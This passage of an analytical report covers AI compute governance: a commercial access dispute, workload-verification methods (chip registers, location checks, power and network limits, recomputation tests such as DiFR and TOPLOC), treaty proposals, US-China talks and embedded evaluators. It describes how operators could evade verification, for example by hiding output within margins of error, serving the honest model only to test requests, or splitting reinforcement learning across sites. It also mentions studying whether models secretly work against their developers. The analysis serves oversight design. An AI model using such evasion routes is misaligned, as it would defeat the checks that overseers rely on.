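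Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic promised to keep increasing the compute for Claude in Cursor. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026).

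OpenAI sells a competing coding agent, Codex, so by Besanson and Celani's conditions it clearly had a reason to weaken Cursor. It also had the means, since withholding new models would have made Cursor less attractive even before the cutoff. But Cursor doesn't seem to have depended on OpenAI enough for the duties to apply. Truell's 5 percent figure may understate how much some customers valued OpenAI's models, because he had an interest in reassuring them. Even so, the case for compulsory access is weak when a tool has other strong suppliers.

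OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived instead of cutting it off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their output, and credited technical progress by both companies.

If those protections work, a better contract could address OpenAI's concern about misuse without ending access. Commercial interests may also have played a part. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed either motive. The companies have not disclosed what SpaceX pays, in The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build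 access to its models* or elsewhere, and they have given few details of the protections, so makers of other coding tools can't tell whether they could get the same terms.

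## Could outsiders verify how inference compute is used?

A rule about inference compute helps only if someone can tell whether the other side is keeping it. OpenAI can at least see the requests that SpaceX's customers send to its models. Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI research would each need workload verification, a way to check from outside what thousands of chips are doing in buildings the other controls.

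An agreement might depend on any of five claims. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | Main evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist, and where | Sales records, inspections and location checks | Chips that never entered the records |
| Which model wrote an answer | A rerun of the request on trusted hardware | Requests that the operator didn't log |
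| How much output a site produces | Logs, compared with the site's chips and power | Work small enough to fit within the margin of error |
| Whether a site only runs models or helps to train them | Network traffic, and records of where output goes | Answers that someone uses for training elsewhere |
| Whether output serves customers or AI research | The content of requests, internal records and staff | Requests that look the same for both purposes |

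An inspector can count chips without knowing anything about the software. To identify which model is running, the inspector also needs the model's weights and a sample of requests. Measuring total output requires a record of every request, and ruling out training requires knowing what happens to the output after it leaves the site. Distinguishing customer use from research is hardest because the same model on the same chips may write the same code for both, so the inspector has to read the request and find out why someone made it.

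### Counting and locating chips

AI chips are easier to count than most dangerous goods, because few factories make them and running many of them takes a lot of power. A register would list each chip by a number assigned at the factory and record every sale, move and retirement. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips they found with the register.

The register would also have to cover chips already in use. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly where all of these are, and smugglers won't report theirs.

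Location checks could reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Shenzhen, which is over 2,500 kilometres away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

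A location check fails if someone can copy the chip's key, and it can't show who is using the chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia. China may also refuse to accept the method. Its internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, and a location check built into an American company's chips would look very similar to a backdoor.

### Power, network traffic and connection limits

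Metering a site's power limits how much computing its operator can hide. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts can run about 665 GB200 racks, so a site that declares 300 racks should draw less than 50 megawatts. The pattern of power use also gives clues about the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. A chatbot's power use drops at night, when fewer people are using it. But research agents can work around the clock, and an operator can smooth out the pattern, so power readings are better for estimating the most computing a site could be doing than for identifying the type of work.

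Network traffic separates ordinary training from inference more clearly. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, while chips that serve users mainly receive and send text. An agreement could therefore limit how fast each group of chips exchanges data with the rest of the site, for example to 100 megabytes a second for each GB200 rack.

- A rack serving Kimi K2.6 at short context writes about 400,000 tokens a second and reads eight times as many. At about 4 bytes per token, that comes to 14 megabytes a second, well within the limit.
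- If several racks train a trillion-weight model together and each sends 2 bytes per weight, one exchange takes five and a half hours. Ten thousand exchanges would take more than six years.

The real margin would be smaller because images and video need far more data than text, and some providers move users' caches between machines. Developers can also compress the corrections or exchange them less often. A single rack could still train a model, but it would need over four years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

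### Rerunning a sample of requests

Inspectors can check which model wrote an answer through recomputation:

1. The operator logs each request with its answer, the model version, the settings and the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. It immediately gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of the log, so that any later change would show.
2. The inspector picks requests from the log at random.
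3. The inspector feeds each request and its logged answer into a copy of the declared model on trusted hardware.
4. Software compares the tokens this copy would have chosen with those in the log.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process the finished answer all at once, as it does in prefill. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues say in *DiFR* (2025) that prefill often handles 3 to 5 times as many tokens per second as decode. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of computers its developers didn't control, says checking can be up to 100 times faster than writing.

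Identical requests don't always produce identical answers. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other users' requests are processed in the same batch. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers turned off random word choice in a large Qwen model, gave it the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different answers.

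DiFR allows for these differences. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random numbers and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of token. An inspector who has the seed can generate the same random numbers, so if the operator is honest, only rounding should make the totals differ. The test measures how far the logged token's total falls below the highest total, averaged over many tokens. If the inspector calculates 7.31 for "dog" and 7.29 for "cat", and the logged token is "cat", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02. A gap of 4 would suggest a different model or different settings.

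Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. With the right model and seed, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the full model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Detecting a compressed cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, the standard test couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature when the honest answers came from several types of machine, but it could when the inspector used the same type of machine as the provider.

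*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save evidence of the calculation itself. Every 32 tokens, the software records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, which rounding affects least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The inspector reruns the text through the model and compares the numbers. In tests on three small models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

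Karvonen and colleagues found TOPLOC's fixed limits too coarse to detect smaller changes, such as compressed weights. More fundamentally, they point out that TOPLOC can show that a model processed a text but not that the model wrote it, because a provider could run any text through the model and save valid evidence. DiFR mostly fixes this weakness by using the seed.

Both teams used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, which many providers use. A mismatch could also come from a bug rather than cheating. Anthropic once served its models for weeks without noticing a bug that kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens. An agreement would need a way to tell such bugs from violations.

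Cryptography could in theory replace the rerun. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can show, without revealing the weights, that it did a calculation correctly. These proofs are still prohibitively slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would take about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and 18 days to check it.

### How many requests must an inspector check?

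Suppose a share f of the answers in a log is false, meaning that the declared model didn't write them. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts at a task:

chance that n checks find at least one false answer = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1 percent of the answers are false, 3,000 checks find at least one with a probability of 95 percent.

| Share of false answers | Checks for a 95 percent chance | Checks for a 99 percent chance |
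|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 | 460 |
| 0.1 percent | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01 percent | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the log, so a provider with a trillion requests needs no more than one with a million. Checks also take little compute. If Kimi K2.6 had generated the answers, a GB200 rack could reprocess 3,000 requests of 9,000 tokens each in about five seconds. The same formula applies to hardware. If 1 percent of the chips on a site's register are missing, checking 300 chosen at random will probably reveal it.

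A tenth of a percent can still be a lot of inference. For OpenAI's API in March 2026, it would have been about 22 billion tokens a day, slightly more than the US military's Maven system processed on its busiest day of the war with Iran.

The 95 percent figure assumes that each check gives the right result. Karvonen and colleagues measured DiFR's accuracy with false alarms limited to 1 percent of honest cases. At that rate, 3,000 checks would produce about 30 false alarms and three real discoveries. Inspectors would have to follow up on each alarm, for example by testing more answers from the same machines.

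The figure is also valid only if the log is complete, since random checks can't find a request that the operator never recorded. An inspector can compare the log with what the site's chips and power could have produced, but only roughly, because output depends so much on context length. If the inspector's estimate could be wrong by 10 percent, the operator of a 100-megawatt site could hide the output of about 66 racks. That is enough for 20,000 long-context agents, two-thirds as many as Anthropic had on its main internal platform in September.

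Inspectors could make omissions harder by attaching their own recording equipment to the site's data links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) includes such network taps in its plans, along with sensors that could measure how much the chips are computing. A tap misses work that stays inside one group of chips, so inspectors would need both kinds of equipment.

### Why "inference only" is a weak promise

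An agreement might allow a site to run models but not to train them. Reinforcement learning weakens this rule because so much of it is inference.

An "inference only" site could generate answers to thousands of practice tasks while a smaller site elsewhere scored them and adjusted the weights. The larger site would load a new version of the model from time to time, but none of its chips would change a weight.

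INTELLECT-2's developers showed that this division of labour is possible. They used other people's computers around the world to generate answers for reinforcement learning. Because they had no reason to trust these computers, they checked the work with TOPLOC. They paid the owners for valid batches and penalised them for invalid ones.

Connection limits would slow this down but not stop it. At 100 megabytes a second, a rack would need 83 minutes to receive the 500 gigabytes of weights for a new version of Kimi K2.6. In that time, it could generate 2 billion tokens with the old version.

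A better rule would probably let a site run only registered versions of a model and require notice before the site loads a new one. Inspectors could check this with recomputation, and reinforcement learning would stand out because it constantly needs new versions. This rule would have gaps too. A small change to the weights may affect so few tokens that inspectors would need much larger samples than those in the DiFR tests. Developers could also use the answers of an unchanged model to train a different one.

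### Customers or research?

Amodei has proposed a waiting period during which a developer couldn't use its new model to help build the next one. Compliance would be the hardest claim to check. A logged request to speed up a matrix multiplication program, for example, could come from a games company or from a researcher preparing the next training run. Recomputation would confirm which model answered but not what the request was for, and the site's power use would look the same in both cases.

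Account names would help an inspector, because a developer's staff and its customers normally use separate accounts. But staff also use models for accounting, customer support and safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its 14-day wait. Customers can also do AI research, including on the developer's behalf. The inspector would therefore have to know who sent a request, which project it belonged to and what happened to the result.

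Anthropic has an index that measures how much of its research Claude leads, which shows that a developer can use models to classify its internal records on a large scale. An outside inspector could use similar records but would depend on Anthropic to provide all of them. The models would also misclassify some records, and a developer accused of breaking the rule could dispute each classification.

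### Can inspectors keep up with the chips?

A developer can switch a machine to another model in about a minute, but inspectors take hours or longer to reach a site. If inspectors make one surprise visit a month and a developer diverts its chips for three days, the visit has a one-in-ten chance of falling during the diversion. To catch such short diversions reliably, inspectors would need equipment that records continuously, and someone would have to check the records promptly.

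How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on what it could achieve. If an attacker diverted a large site's chips to hacking for a day, an alarm the next morning would come too late. Research builds up over months, so a developer that broke a 90-day waiting rule for one day would gain little. An inspector could therefore check the logs weekly.

Inspectors who can't stop a violation can only deter it. If they check one batch in a hundred, the penalty must exceed about a hundred times the gain to deter cheating. INTELLECT-2's developers could set such penalties because only small sums of money were at stake, but a state that expected a decisive military advantage might not fear any penalty other states could impose.

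### Secrets, costs and readiness

Recomputation requires giving the inspector some of the developer's most sensitive information: the model's weights, which are valuable to thieves, and users' requests, which may contain medical records, company code or military plans. A trusted machine inside the operator's building could rerun the requests and send out only a pass or a fail. The operator would have to be sure that the machine leaked nothing, and the inspector would have to be sure that the operator hadn't tampered with it. Baker and colleagues treat the security of the equipment and the storage of sensitive data as separate problems.

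Storage and computing would be cheap compared with secure equipment at every site, staff to investigate alarms, and any capacity that operators lost to connection limits. At TOPLOC's rate, OpenAI's API traffic in March 2026 would have produced at most 174 terabytes of evidence a day, which fits on nine 20-terabyte hard drives.

Karvonen and colleagues have released DiFR as open-source software that works with vLLM, which many providers use to run models. Anyone can already use it to test a company that hosts an open model, by requesting answers with random sampling turned off. But a dishonest host could run the right model only for such requests. Checking everyday traffic requires the host to share its random seeds and sampling method. Outsiders can't check a closed model this way without its weights.

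### What three proposals would allow

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early plan for monitoring chips to detect large training runs that broke agreed rules. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they had produced those weights, and inspectors would track the chip supply to stop anyone secretly building up a large stock. Shavit designed the system to keep models and data confidential and to leave consumer devices alone.

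Shavit's plan doesn't limit inference, so a developer could run any number of research agents on a permitted model. Snapshots from a chip used only for inference could still reveal a forbidden training run, because the developer would have to explain where the weights came from.

Baker and colleagues' plan covers the use of models as well as their development. It has six layers of verification, so that inspectors don't have to rely on any single method. One layer is in the chips, and the others use separate equipment or people. Supporting methods include whistleblower programmes, reruns of part of a site's work and checks on non-AI computing. The plan can support different rules, so what it allows for inference depends on what states agree.

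The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous AI research. People could keep using safe, current AI applications. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

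| Proposal | Main target | Customer service | AI research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Large training runs | Allowed | Allowed |
| Baker and colleagues | Whatever large-scale development or use states agree to limit | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and dangerous research | Current, safe uses allowed | Presumably banned if they do dangerous research |

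Stricter proposals require inspectors to know more. Under Shavit's proposal, they would mainly examine chips and model weights. Under the MIRI draft, they would also have to decide which research is dangerous, even when it uses only existing models and little hardware. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

### Talks between the United States and China

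As of early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had announced no inspections of each other's data centres. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next round of talks in November. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

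US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could give their experts some experience working together, but it wouldn't let either country check how the other uses its chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that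 China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

Workload verification would not help much in checking the military promise, even if the two governments put that promise in writing. An inspector might be able to prove which model suggested a target, but not how carefully an officer considered the suggestion before approving it.

The incident channel is more practical. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He suggests that technical staff run the channel. They could later help negotiate inspections, but the channel would carry only what each government chose to report.

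Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. Trump has sent mixed signals. He said after Shenzhen that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". His government had also tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

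### Evaluators inside the developers

American developers have given outside evaluators more access than the two governments have given each other. Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly.

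Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's report on chemical and biological weapons risks, needs permission to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and try to make them misbehave.

Accenture's independence is in doubt. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

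On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, including during internal use. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

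No law requires developers to allow such verification. In the voluntary White House accord of September, six companies promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both developers and evaluators consider the science too weak to guarantee how models will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that test results may be poor evidence of how a model acts in other settings. This problem matters less when checking a developer's compute use, because an evaluator can look up past jobs in internal records instead of predicting behaviour.

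The evaluators mainly assess the risks of models rather than track chips, but they can more easily find out what a developer's agents are for than an inspector with a power meter can, because they can read internal documents and talk to staff. METR's team could probably check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, for example, if it could see which model each research agent used. But it would need the architecture to rerun Claude's answers on its own hardware, and customer data to confirm that the remaining requests came from customers. A Chinese inspector would also have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by the American company they were checking.
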